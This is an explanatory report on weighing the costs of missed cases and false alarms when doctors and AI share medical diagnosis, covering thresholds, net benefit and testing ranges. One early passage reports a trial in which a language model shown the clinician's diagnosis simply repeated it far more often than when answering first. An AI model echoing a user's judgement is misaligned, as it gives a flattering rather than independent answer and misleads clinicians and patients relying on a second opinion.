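# Costing human and AI errors in medical diagnosis and other safety-critical decisions

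## Diagnosis with AI advice and the errors it can produce

Medical diagnosis means finding out which disease, if any, explains a patient's symptoms or test results. Doctors increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray or suggests diagnoses from a written history. In a few narrow uses, the AI decides without a doctor. Both doctor and AI can be wrong, and each can cause or correct the other's mistakes. Costing these errors means quantifying the harm and expense that each kind of mistake causes, estimating how often it happens under different ways of dividing the work between doctor and AI, and comparing the totals.

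This report distinguishes two kinds of diagnostic error. A missed case (false negative) is a patient who has the disease but whom the doctor or the AI judges not to have it, such as a man who goes home from hospital with an undetected stroke. A false alarm (false positive) is a patient who does not have the disease but whom the doctor or the AI judges to have it, such as a woman who undergoes a biopsy for a harmless shadow on her mammogram (breast X-ray). Each counts as one error, although hardly anyone would call them equally bad.

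### Where AI enters a diagnosis

In the most familiar arrangement, the AI gives an opinion and the doctor decides. The doctor's judgement is independent of the AI's only if the doctor commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion. But a language model (an AI that reads and writes text) that is shown the doctor's diagnosis may then repeat it instead of giving an independent opinion. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomized trial in which the model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, against 3% when it answered first. The comparison covers only 58 sampled cases, and the trial's researchers made it after the fact, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

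Advice on images has a longer history. Since the early 2000s, vendors have sold tools that mark a region of a mammogram for the doctor to inspect, and newer ones also rate how suspicious the region looks (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*).

AI can also serve as an extra reader. Germany's breast-screening programme, like many others, has two radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) read each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, summarised in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, an AI acted as a third reader, and the two radiologists could not see its results. Mammograms that the AI scored above a preset risk level went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged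 them. An AI in that position can add false alarms, but it cannot by itself turn a detected cancer into a missed one. It helps only if it catches cancers that both radiologists overlook. Amoei and colleagues make the general point that a second check reduces error only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first.

In triage, the AI sorts the cases and people read them. The Swedish MASAI trial, included in the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the second group, the AI sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also gave the radiologists decision support. Their reading workload fell by 44%. If the AI wrongly gives a mammogram a low score, only one radiologist reads it instead of two.

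A few AI systems now decide alone. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced EU clearance for an AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads every other mammogram, and the clearance covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms. The AI cannot recall anyone, so the only error it can make on its own is to miss a case. Vara says about 97% of mammograms are normal, which is why automating their reading is appealing. But Constantin points out that the company's headline study tested a different way of using the AI.

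Utah has allowed AI to take part in treatment. A January announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), introduced a programme in which an AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. A one-year acne pilot followed in October, using an app from the startup Nolla Health that analyses a scan of the patient's face, scores the acne and chooses among eight approved treatments. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), doctors will check the first 100 prescriptions before they reach the pharmacy, review the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after the fact, and then review at least 10% each month. Nolla Health's chief executive describes the possible side effects as local irritation or dryness, so a wrong prescription here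 should do little harm.

Research systems can manage a whole diagnostic work-up. Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed cases more accurately than generalist physicians and chose tests with a lower estimated cost, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). However, the cases were simulated, and more can go wrong in a real consultation.

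### One patient and the places where an error can start

Consider a 62-year-old man who sees his general practitioner about a cough that has lasted two months. He has early lung cancer. The practice uses an AI that suggests diagnoses from the doctor's typed notes, and the local hospital uses another that marks suspicious spots on chest X-rays.

Errors can begin in the conversation between doctor and patient. The man has lost weight but doesn't think it matters, and the doctor does not ask. The AI receives only her notes, so it lists bronchitis first. She already suspected bronchitis and takes the agreement as confirmation, although both opinions rest on the same incomplete history. Then she has to decide whether to order an X-ray. If she doesn't, the image-reading AI can't help, however good it is. If she does, the radiologist may overlook a faint shadow and the AI may fail to mark it, or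 the radiologist may dismiss a correct mark as a blood vessel. Even if the report correctly recommends a CT scan, it may sit unread in an inbox while the patient assumes that no news is good news.

Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, looked at how often each stage fails. Pairs of trained GPs reviewed the notes of 2,057 randomly chosen adult consultations from 2013–2014 in 21 English general practices. They agreed on a possible, likely or certain missed opportunity in 89 consultations (4.3%). Of these cases, 68% involved a problem in the encounter itself (history, examination, ordering tests), 48% a problem in follow-up, and 35% a problem in carrying out or interpreting a test. These shares overlap because 72% of the cases had at least two breakdowns. The reviewers judged that 37% of the cases led to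 moderate or severe avoidable harm.

So an AI that reads images works on the stage where the reviewers found problems least often. The true difference between stages may be larger, since written notes rarely show questions a doctor failed to ask.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, so the prevalence, or share who are ill, is 10%. A reader's sensitivity is the share of ill patients the reader detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients the reader clears. Accuracy is the share of all patients the reader judges correctly. Suppose also that a missed case costs 10 units and that needless treatment after a false alarm costs 1.

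| Reader | Missed cases | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 60% | 93% | 90% | 460 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 190 |
| Calls everyone healthy | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 1,000 |
| Calls everyone ill | 0 | 900 | 100% | 0% | 10% | 900 |

Readers A and B are both 90% accurate, with 100 mistakes each, but A's mistakes cost more than twice as much as B's. A reader who declares everyone healthy is also 90% accurate but misses every sick patient. Treating everyone is wrong 90% of the time, yet it still costs less than declaring everyone healthy.

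The number that matters for an individual patient is the probability of disease, which is the chance that she is ill given everything the doctor knows so far. Before anyone examines her, it equals the prevalence among people like her, and each finding changes it. If reader B flags her, the probability rises from 10% to 50%, because B flags 90 ill patients and 90 healthy ones. If B clears her, it falls to about 1.2%, because 10 of the 820 patients B clears are ill.

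The chance that a flagged patient is ill depends heavily on prevalence. If the same reader B screens a population where 1% are ill, B flags 9 ill patients and 99 healthy ones per thousand, so a flagged patient has only about an 8% chance of disease. Breast screening resembles this second population, since standard double reading in the MASAI trial found 5 cancers per 1,000 women. A program that called every mammogram normal would be right roughly 99% of the time.

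Measured figures for readers with AI support are less dramatic than the invented ones. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a reading experiment in which AI support raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. Applied to the 1,000 patients, that means 3 fewer missed cases and 18 fewer false alarms, and the error cost drops from 377 to 329 units. The comparison is easy here because both kinds of error fell. The same document also cites a review of sixteen studies in which AI generally had higher sensitivity than radiologists but slightly lower specificity, so which reader is better depends on what each error costs.

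### Four things advice can do to a judgement

For a yes-or-no question such as "is this cancer?", a disagreement means that exactly one of the two is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separates four outcomes, here in plainer words than its own:

- A correct judgement kept: the doctor is right, the AI is wrong, and the doctor does not budge.
- A correct judgement spoiled: the doctor is right, the AI is wrong, and the doctor switches.
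- An error rescued: the doctor is wrong, the AI is right, and the doctor switches.
- An error left standing: the doctor is wrong, the AI is right, and the doctor does not budge.

Researchers call it over-reliance when wrong advice leads a doctor to abandon a correct judgement, and under-reliance when a doctor keeps a wrong judgement despite correct advice. The ideal is to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance. When the doctor and the AI agree, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the advice. Both may be right, or they may have made a shared error (also called a double fault), where each of them, judging alone, gets the case wrong.

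To sort cases this way, someone has to record the doctor's opinion before the AI's appears. Otherwise, an error that the AI's advice corrected looks the same in the final record as a judgement that was correct all along. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in radiography, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after they saw the AI's feedback when it was correct, and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points.

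Misleading AI advice harmed nurses' performance far more in another experiment. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes how 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. They distinguished emergencies from other cases 53–67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that unaided nurses found easy, so much of the decline came from participants misjudging cases they would have got right without it. Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to give an AI's advice more weight than it deserves.

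Comparing how many errors AI advice corrects with how many it introduces is still not enough, because the errors can differ in kind. Suppose AI advice corrects 30 of reader B's 90 false alarms but turns 5 of B's 90 correct detections into missed cases. B's total errors fall from 100 to 75, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92.5%. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would report a success, even though missed cases rose from 10 to 15 and the error cost rose from 190 units to 210.

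### Safety-critical decisions outside medicine

A decision is safety-critical when a mistake can kill or injure people, often with little time to notice and undo it. This includes diagnosis and much of the work in cockpits and control rooms. AI Frontiers describes two imagined failures: an AI weather monitor misses a sudden microburst as a passenger jet is landing, and an AI that filters alarms in a nuclear plant labels a slow fall in coolant pressure as benign. In medical terms, both are missed cases. The same method of costing errors applies because the danger is either present or absent, the alarm either sounds or stays silent, and the two possible errors have very different costs. Real danger is also rare, so most alarms from even a good detector are false, as they are for reader B at 1% prevalence. Filtering spares crews and operators some of these false alarms but risks hiding a real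 one.

### The scale of diagnostic harm

Research on clinical AI often starts from the estimate that 795,000 people in the United States die or become permanently disabled each year because a clinician missed a dangerous disease or recognised it too late. The estimate comes from *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023), which multiplies the number of people who get each disease by the share whose diagnosis goes wrong and who then suffer serious harm.

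The calculation for stroke started from the 952,000 or so Americans who had one each year. Clinical studies put the share of missed or late diagnoses at 17.5%, or some 166,000 errors. The researchers estimated that 9.8% of all stroke patients, some 94,000, died or became permanently disabled after such an error. They did the same for 14 other diseases, added estimates for the remaining vascular events, infections and cancers, and reached 603,000 serious harms. Earlier clinical research attributed 75.8% of all serious harms to these three groups, so they divided by 0.758 to cover every disease. This gave a total of about 795,000 serious harms a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000, made up of 371,000 deaths and 424,000 permanent disabilities.

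The miss rate varies widely by disease, from 1.5% for heart attack to 62% for spinal abscess, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Report Highlights Public Health Impact of Serious Harms From Diagnostic Error* (2023). By the study's figures, a missed stroke leads to serious harm more than half the time, compared with about one time in eight for a missed case among the less prominent vascular diseases. The risk of such harm in any single visit to a doctor is small, under 0.1%.

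The weakest part of the estimate is the rate at which errors lead to serious harm. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial in the same journal, trace this rate to five studies with 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors. Two of the five asked physicians to recall an error, and people tend to remember the disastrous ones. They also object to counting secondary diagnoses in hospital records as if missing them did as much damage. Without those diagnoses the total drops to 549,000, which they think is probably closer to the truth. They would also say that errors "contributed to" these harms, since a very sick patient might have died anyway. These are good objections, and the lower figure, still about half a million people a year, is safer to use in a cost calculation. The disease counts date from 2012–2014, so nearly all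 of this is a baseline for medicine before the current generation of AI.

The estimate also covers only missed cases, so it leaves out patients who took drugs for diseases they did not have and the harm from excessive testing. Newman-Toker and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that reducing missed cases by accepting more false alarms should not count as improving diagnosis. They are right that this trade doesn't make a test better at telling ill patients from healthy ones, but whether a hospital should make it also depends on what each error costs. Moving from reader A to reader B swaps 30 missed cases for 30 extra false alarms and saves 270 units, but it would save nothing if the two errors cost the same.

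## Putting a cost on each kind of error

In the running example of 1,000 patients, a missed case costs 10 units, needless treatment costs 1, and a test costs 0.1, where one unit is the harm and expense of treating one healthy patient. These figures are made up. A hospital has to find its own, and people disagree about how.

### What needs a price

The cost of a missed case is what the patient loses by not getting treatment in time, plus the extra care that a more advanced disease requires. It is the difference between the same patient's outcomes with and without a timely diagnosis, so missing an untreatable disease has a far lower cost than the disease itself.

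The cost of a false alarm depends on what the doctor does next. In the running example, she treats the patient. In breast screening, she orders more imaging or a biopsy. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) puts that follow-up care at about $1,200 per false alarm, which leaves out the woman's weeks of worry. Every test has a cost, whether the patient is ill or healthy, and an unclear result often leads to another test.

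Time also needs a price. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) proposes a formula for choosing between language models. For each question put to the AI, the formula adds the price of running it, a price per second of waiting, a price of error if the answer is wrong, and a price of abstention if the AI declines to answer. The paper links the price of waiting to wages, so $1 a minute corresponds to $60 an hour. This works for a doctor waiting at a screen but not for a patient, since an hour can decide the outcome of a stroke and makes no difference to most slow-growing cancers. Newman-Toker and colleagues include late diagnoses among missed cases, so a hospital that uses their figures would count the same delay twice if it also charged for it separately.

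Zellinger and Thomson use one price for every wrong answer. Diagnosis needs at least two.

### Ways of setting the prices

Money is the easiest unit for costs that are billed. OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* estimates that misdiagnosis, underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis account for 17.5% of health spending, or 1.8% of GDP in a typical member country. This estimate covers only direct financial costs, so a fatal error can look cheap because a dead patient needs no further care. Because it is a combined total, it also doesn't show how the costs of the two kinds of error compare.

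Malpractice payments put a price on missed cases, but they can overstate the average cost because they cover only cases that led to legal claims. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki cite payments of nearly $1 million per litigated case of missed breast cancer. That is about 800 times the $1,200 cost of a false alarm, but most missed cancers may never reach a court. If one in 100 led to such a payment, the average would be $10,000 per missed cancer and the ratio would be about 8 to 1.

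Health economists more often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines length and quality of life, so that one QALY is a year in full health. Suppose a patient loses half a QALY from a missed case and a twentieth of one from needless treatment. The ratio is 10 to 1, as in the running example, and calculating it doesn't require putting a price on life. Adding the cost of a test requires an exchange rate between QALYs and money. NICE, the body that decides which medicines are worth buying for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, now uses £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. At £30,000, a missed case costs £15,000, needless treatment costs £1,500, and a test at 0.1 unit costs £150. A patient's QALYs leave out lost earnings and the effect on relatives, and a few weeks of fear barely change them.

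Another approach is to ask people what risk would make them act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do at most ten prostate biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. She accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, so she regards missing a cancer as nine times worse than doing a needless biopsy. Patients can answer the same question. A man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below it, considers a missed cancer four times worse than a needless biopsy, according to *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*. However, most people who answer have experienced neither error and may choose differently when the risk is their own.

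Researchers can also infer the ratio from doctors' past decisions. One such estimate for radiologists gave a cost ratio of one half, meaning they acted as if a missed case were only twice as bad as a false alarm. The estimate depends on what researchers assume the doctors believed. A doctor who mistakes a 5% risk for a 20% risk and orders a biopsy will seem more afraid of missing cancer than she is. Her choices may also reflect her own legal costs, which aren't part of the harm to the patient.

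### The treatment threshold

Once both errors have a cost, the doctor can work out how likely a disease must be before treatment makes sense. Let *p* be the probability of disease, *M* the cost of a missed case and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Treating is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so it costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average. Not treating is a mistake only if she is ill, so it costs *p* × *M*. The two are equal when

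*p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The treatment threshold is the probability of illness above which treating costs less on average than not treating. In the running example it is 1 / (1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. If one of eleven patients is ill, treating all of them means ten needless treatments, which cost 10 units in total, and treating none means one missed case, which also costs 10.

The 10% prevalence among the 1,000 patients is just above the threshold, so treating everyone costs slightly less than treating no one. Patients whom reader B flags have a 50% chance of disease, well above the threshold, and those B clears have a 1.2% chance, well below it, so the doctor should treat only the flagged ones. At 1% prevalence, a flagged patient has only an 8% chance of disease, which is below the threshold. Treating every flagged patient would then cost 109 units per thousand people, against 100 for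 treating no one. A flag in this population therefore justifies at most another test, even though B is equally skilled in both.

The idea comes from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who set it out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They wrote the threshold as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. This is the same formula, because the benefit of treating an ill patient is the cost of missing her. With *B* = 10 and *H* = 1, the threshold is again 1/11.

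Their version makes it clear that a more effective treatment lowers the threshold. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack in 1% of the people who take it. The threshold is a 10% risk of a heart attack, because at that level the drug lowers the risk by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a weight for the patient's values. Someone who minds the side effect twice as much as a heart attack has twice the threshold, which is 20% if the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks.

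Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm twice. In some conditions, the outcome that treatment should prevent also defines the disease. For example, a patient who has had a blood clot may take blood thinners to prevent another, and doctors diagnose a recurrence by finding the new clot. If the chance of a new clot enters the calculation both as the probability of disease and as part of the harm from not treating, the threshold comes out too high. They propose taking the underlying condition as certain and asking what risk of another clot justifies the drug. They think this mistake helps explain why calculated thresholds often look implausible compared with what doctors do. Other researchers attribute the difference to regret and other departures from rational choice theory. Under either explanation, a doctor whose practice differs from the formula is not necessarily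 wrong.

### Net benefit and decision curves

The threshold settles what to do for one patient. To compare readers or AI systems across many patients, Vickers and colleagues use net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false alarms / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

True positives are ill patients whom the reader detects, *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the treatment threshold. When *t* = 1/11, the weight *t* / (1 − *t*) equals the cost ratio, 1/10. Reader B detects 90 ill patients and raises 90 false alarms among 1,000 people, so B's net benefit is 0.090 − 0.009 = 0.081. Reader A's net benefit is 0.054, while treating everyone gives 0.010 and treating no one gives 0. B is therefore worth as much as a reader who detects 81 ill patients per 1,000 people and raises no false alarms.

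Net benefit is another way to express error cost. Using B instead of treating no one lowers the error cost by 810 units, which is equivalent to avoiding 81 missed cases at 10 units each. Where doctors normally treat everyone, counting the treatments avoided can be more natural. B's error cost is 710 units lower than that of treating everyone, which is equivalent to sparing 71 in every 100 patients a needless treatment without missing any cases.

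A decision curve is a graph of net benefit across many thresholds. Vickers and colleagues draw one for a hypothetical study of men with raised prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker. In the study, 10% of the men have a dangerous cancer. Using a prediction model to choose whom to biopsy has a higher net benefit than giving everyone a biopsy, unless the threshold is below 2 or 3%. They stop the graph at 20% because they think no doctor or patient could reasonably insist on a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy. The model has the higher net benefit at nearly all the thresholds people actually argue about, so a hospital could adopt it without settling on one.

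### Trying a range of cost ratios

The choice is less clear for the AI advice that cut reader B's false alarms from 90 to 60 but raised B's missed cases from 10 to 15. The table keeps the cost of a false alarm at 1 unit and varies the cost of a missed case.

| Cost of a missed case | Treatment threshold | B alone | B with AI advice | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 110 | **90** | 900 |
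| 4 | 20% | 130 | **120** | 900 |
| 6 | 14% | **150** | **150** | 900 |
| 10 | 9% | **190** | 210 | 900 |
| 19 | 5% | **280** | 345 | 900 |
| 100 | 1% | 1,090 | 1,560 | **900** |

The advice is worth having only if a missed case is less than six times as bad as a false alarm, and reasonable people disagree about whether it is. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, which tests a model that reads breast cell samples, treats thresholds from 5% to 30% as plausible. These imply that a missed cancer is anywhere from 19 times (at 5%) to 2.3 times (at 30%) as bad as a needless referral. A hospital that reported only the row for 10 would hide that its conclusion depends on a disputed number.

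Zellinger and Thomson likewise recommend trying many prices, and find that the best choice often stays the same over a wide range. They also suggest averaging over the possible prices when the right one is unknown. Averaging is safe if both errors are priced in money, but if only their ratio is used, the result can depend on which error is fixed at 1 unit. Suppose a hospital thinks a missed case is equally likely to be 2 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it fixes a false alarm at 1 unit, a missed case costs 10.5 on average, and B does better alone. If it fixes a missed case at 1 unit instead, with the same beliefs, a false alarm costs either 0.5 or 0.05, which averages 0.28, and B does better with the advice.

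Published methods differ in the same way. Decision curves fix the cost of a missed case, so the weight on a false alarm climbs ever more steeply as the threshold rises. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares them with Brier curves, a related cost graph in which that weight rises in a straight line. Both methods rank readers identically at any single threshold, but their averages over thresholds can favour different readers. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) builds uncertain cost ratios into a single score, but acknowledges that the meaning of varying them remains "under-theorized". For now it's better to print the whole table than to average it.

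### Rare catastrophes

The cost of a missed case is an average. Suppose that 95 of every 100 missed cases cost only 2 units, because the doctor finds the disease soon afterwards, and the other 5 cost 162 units because the patient dies. The average is 10. A trial in which reader B misses ten cases has about a 60% chance of including no deaths. Researchers who estimated the cost from such a trial would set it at 2 units and recommend the AI advice, even though B alone is the better choice at the true average. They should therefore estimate the cost of a missed case from many more records than a single trial can supply.

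Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, who study how to insure AI developers against claims, prefer to measure the worst outcomes directly, using conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. Among the missed cases above, the worst 5% average 162 units. In a modelled case study of mammography, conditional value-at-risk was 77% higher in screening and 297% higher in diagnostic use when the AI was tuned for the highest accuracy than when it was tuned to minimise this risk. Accuracy is a weak baseline, though, and tuning for the lowest average cost should remove part of the gap.

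Their argument about scale is stronger. Many hospitals may run the same software with the same settings, so one flaw can cause many errors at once. An insurer that has to pay for all of them in one year has good reason to look beyond the average. For patients, a hundred deaths in one year are as bad as a hundred spread over ten, so the average is still the right measure of harm to them, provided it includes catastrophes.

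### A price derived from malpractice payouts

Zellinger and Thomson work through an estimate of what one diagnostic error costs. They start from four numbers:

- An average payout of $500,000 per lawsuit, rounded up from $485,348 in Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*.
- A two-thirds chance that a lawsuit stems from a genuine error.
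- One lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses. They take a doctor's risk of a claim as 7.4% a year, or one claim every 13.5 years, and assume three diagnoses an hour.
- One error per 100 diagnoses, a rough guess from research in which 1 in 20 adults experiences a diagnostic error each year.

The chance that an error leads to a lawsuit is then (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100), or 1 in 1,500. Multiplying by $500,000 gives $333. Zellinger and Thomson adopt "about $1,000" without explaining the increase, and later use a range of $100 to $1,000.

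Even $333 is probably too high as an estimate of payouts. The $485,348 is an average over paid claims only, and 44% of the claims that Studdert and colleagues reviewed received nothing. The 7.4% counts all claims and comes from Jena and colleagues' *Malpractice risk according to physician specialty* (2011), where only 1.6% of doctors a year had a claim that led to payment, and the average payment was $274,887. Those figures lower the estimate to about $40 per error. Legal defence, which averaged $52,521 per claim in Studdert and colleagues' sample, would add about $35. Doctors also face fewer lawsuits now. *Medical liability claim frequency among U.S. physicians* (Hardiman, 2026), an American Medical Association report, found that 1.8% had been sued in the previous year. That rate and the 7.4% come from different kinds of data, but lowering the $40 in proportion would give about $10, in the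 dollars of two decades ago.

$333 is far too low an estimate of the harm to patients. Studdert and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most patients injured by negligence never sue, and 27% of the claims in which their own reviewers found an error ended without payment. The fall in lawsuits would also cut the estimated cost of each error by about three-quarters, although a patient with an undetected stroke is no better off because fewer people sue.

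One way to check the $333 figure is to work out the value it implies for a death. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that 371,000 deaths a year result from 2.59 million missed or late diagnoses of dangerous diseases, or one death per seven errors. The proportion is the same under their more conservative assumptions. At $333 per error, seven errors cost about $2,300, so the implied value of a death is at most $2,300, even if disabilities count for nothing. This is a little unfair, because the $333 also covers minor errors. But even if the deaths are spread over 100 million diagnostic errors a year, near the top of the range in earlier research, the implied value of a death is only about $90,000.

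Pricing the error by the health lost gives a much higher figure. If each of those deaths lost the patient only one QALY, valued at £30,000, a missed dangerous disease would cost about £4,300 on average from deaths alone. At ten QALYs per death, it would cost £43,000. The range is wide because nobody knows how many years a prompt diagnosis would have given these patients, but all of it is above $1,000.

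Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as the amount the organisation using the AI would pay to avoid it. Payouts are a reasonable starting point for estimating that amount, but the estimate is misleading if a hospital treats it as the value of its patients' health. In their tests on hard mathematics questions, with waiting time priced at $10 a minute, slower "reasoning" models were worth using once an error cost more than about $100. A hospital that counted only the $40 in payouts would therefore choose the faster, less accurate model, even though counting the harm to patients would favour the slower one.

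### Who should set the ratio

The patient has an obvious claim to decide how the two errors are weighed, since both happen to her. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient who has school-age children and wants any lethal cancer found early with one who dislikes invasive procedures, so one ratio of costs can't serve both. They say the doctor sets the ratio for each patient, often after a discussion, because the doctor knows better what a biopsy or a late diagnosis involves. But a patient who insists on a scan doesn't suffer the delay to people behind her in the queue, and a doctor may set the ratio to protect herself.

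Those who pay for care do see the needs of all the patients waiting for it. But if the payer is a hospital that counts only its own expenses, harm for which patients can't sue costs it nothing. A public body can take a wider view, and NICE argues that an elected government should decide overall spending in a tax-funded service. The drawback is that a government can raise the amount it will spend per QALY even when patients don't value their health any more than before, as its recent decision shows. NICE had not formally raised its range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY since its founding in 1999. The increase came as the UK struck a trade deal with the United States, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, and NICE described it as support for the life sciences sector and the wider economy.

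Specifying which decision the ratio is for resolves much of this dispute. A screening programme has to apply one rule to everyone and share out scarce scans, so a public body should set its ratio and publish it. Whether one patient takes a drug with unpleasant side effects is mostly her own decision. AI software that reports only "suspicious" or "clear" has a ratio built in, even if its developer didn't choose one deliberately. If the software instead reports an accurate probability, the patient and her doctor can choose the ratio themselves.

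### Harms that resist a common scale

Some people refuse to put costs on errors at all because they believe a death and a needless biopsy are different in kind, and no number of biopsies adds up to a death. A milder objection is that the costs can't be measured. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* holds that the gain from a correct detection and the loss from a false alarm are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

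Vickers and colleagues answer that nobody can use a prediction without a threshold. If a model puts a man's risk of cancer at 40% and no one can tell whether that is high or low, the model is useless to him. Once a hospital decides to do biopsies at 10%, it is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy, even if everyone there would refuse to say so. Most decisions also need less precision than the milder objection implies. Reader B beats both treating everyone and treating no one as long as a missed case is between 1 and 81 times as bad as a false alarm, and few people would name a ratio outside that range.

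The stronger objection is partly right. A hospital can act as if one death equalled a certain number of biopsies without anyone having considered and accepted that trade. The total cost also hides who suffers. Ten units may be one person's missed cancer or ten people's needless treatment, and someone can reasonably care more about the first. Hospitals can partly answer this objection by publishing the numbers of missed cases and false alarms next to the total cost, so that a reader who rejects the cost ratio can still judge the result.

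## When a further test is worth ordering

With a treatment threshold of 1/11, a doctor who has to decide now should treat any patient whose chance of disease is above about 9%. Usually she can also order a test first and base her decision on the result. The test costs something and is sometimes wrong, so it is worth ordering only if the result would change her decision often enough to justify the cost.

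### The testing range

Suppose a test costs 0.1 unit and is as accurate as reader B, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The doctor treats only if the result is positive. If *p* is the probability of disease before the test, doing nothing costs 10*p* per patient on average and treating costs 1 − *p*, as before. Testing and acting on the result costs 0.2 + 0.9*p*. This is 0.1 for the test, 10 × 0.1*p* for the tenth of ill patients it misses, and 0.1 × (1 − *p*) for the tenth of healthy patients it flags.

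Testing costs the same as doing nothing when 10*p* = 0.2 + 0.9*p*, or *p* = 0.2/9.1, about 2.2%. It costs the same as treating when 1 − *p* = 0.2 + 0.9*p*, or *p* = 0.8/1.9, about 42%. Between these two probabilities, called the testing range, ordering the test costs less on average than treating or doing nothing without it. The 1,000 patients, with a prevalence of 10%, fall well inside this range. Testing all of them costs 290 units (190 for reader B's errors plus 100 for the tests), compared with 900 for treating everyone and 1,000 for treating no one.

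For a test that costs *c*, with sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*, the two ends are

lower end = (*c* + (1 − *Sp*) × *F*) / (*Se* × *M* + (1 − *Sp*) × *F*)

upper end = (*Sp* × *F* − *c*) / (*Sp* × *F* + (1 − *Se*) × *M*)

where *M* is again the cost of a missed case and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Pauker and Kassirer derived both ends in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, where they called the lower one the "testing" threshold and the upper one the "test-treatment" threshold.

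The doctor should treat a patient with a 50% chance of disease without testing her, even though her case is as uncertain as it can be. A negative result would still leave her with a 10% chance of disease, which is above the treatment threshold. The doctor would treat her whatever the test showed, so the money spent on it would be wasted. Testing is also a waste of money when a patient's chance of disease is below 1.1%, because even a positive result would leave it under 9%, too low for the doctor to treat.

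The range depends on the test:

| Test | Cost | Sensitivity | Specificity | Testing range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 2.2% to 42% |
| Free | 0 | 90% | 90% | 1.1% to 47% |
| Expensive | 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 6.6% to 21% |
| Fewer false alarms | 0.1 | 90% | 99% | 1.2% to 45% |
| Fewer missed cases | 0.1 | 99% | 90% | 2.0% to 80% |
| Inaccurate | 0.1 | 70% | 70% | 5.5% to 16% |

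A higher price narrows the range from both sides, and above about 0.73 units a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity is never worth ordering. Better specificity mainly lowers the bottom of the range, because most low-risk patients are healthy and false alarms are the main drawback of testing them. Better sensitivity mainly raises the top, because the doctor can then trust a negative result enough to withhold treatment from someone who had seemed likely to be ill.

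These figures assume that the doctor can order only one test. If the doctor can repeat it, and errors in the two results are independent, the range widens to roughly 1.5% to 75%. A patient with a 50% chance of disease is now worth testing, because a negative result lowers that chance to 10% and the doctor can then use a second test to decide whether to treat. The expected loss under this plan is 0.30 units, compared with 0.50 for treating the patient immediately. Much of this gain disappears if the second test tends to be wrong when the first is.

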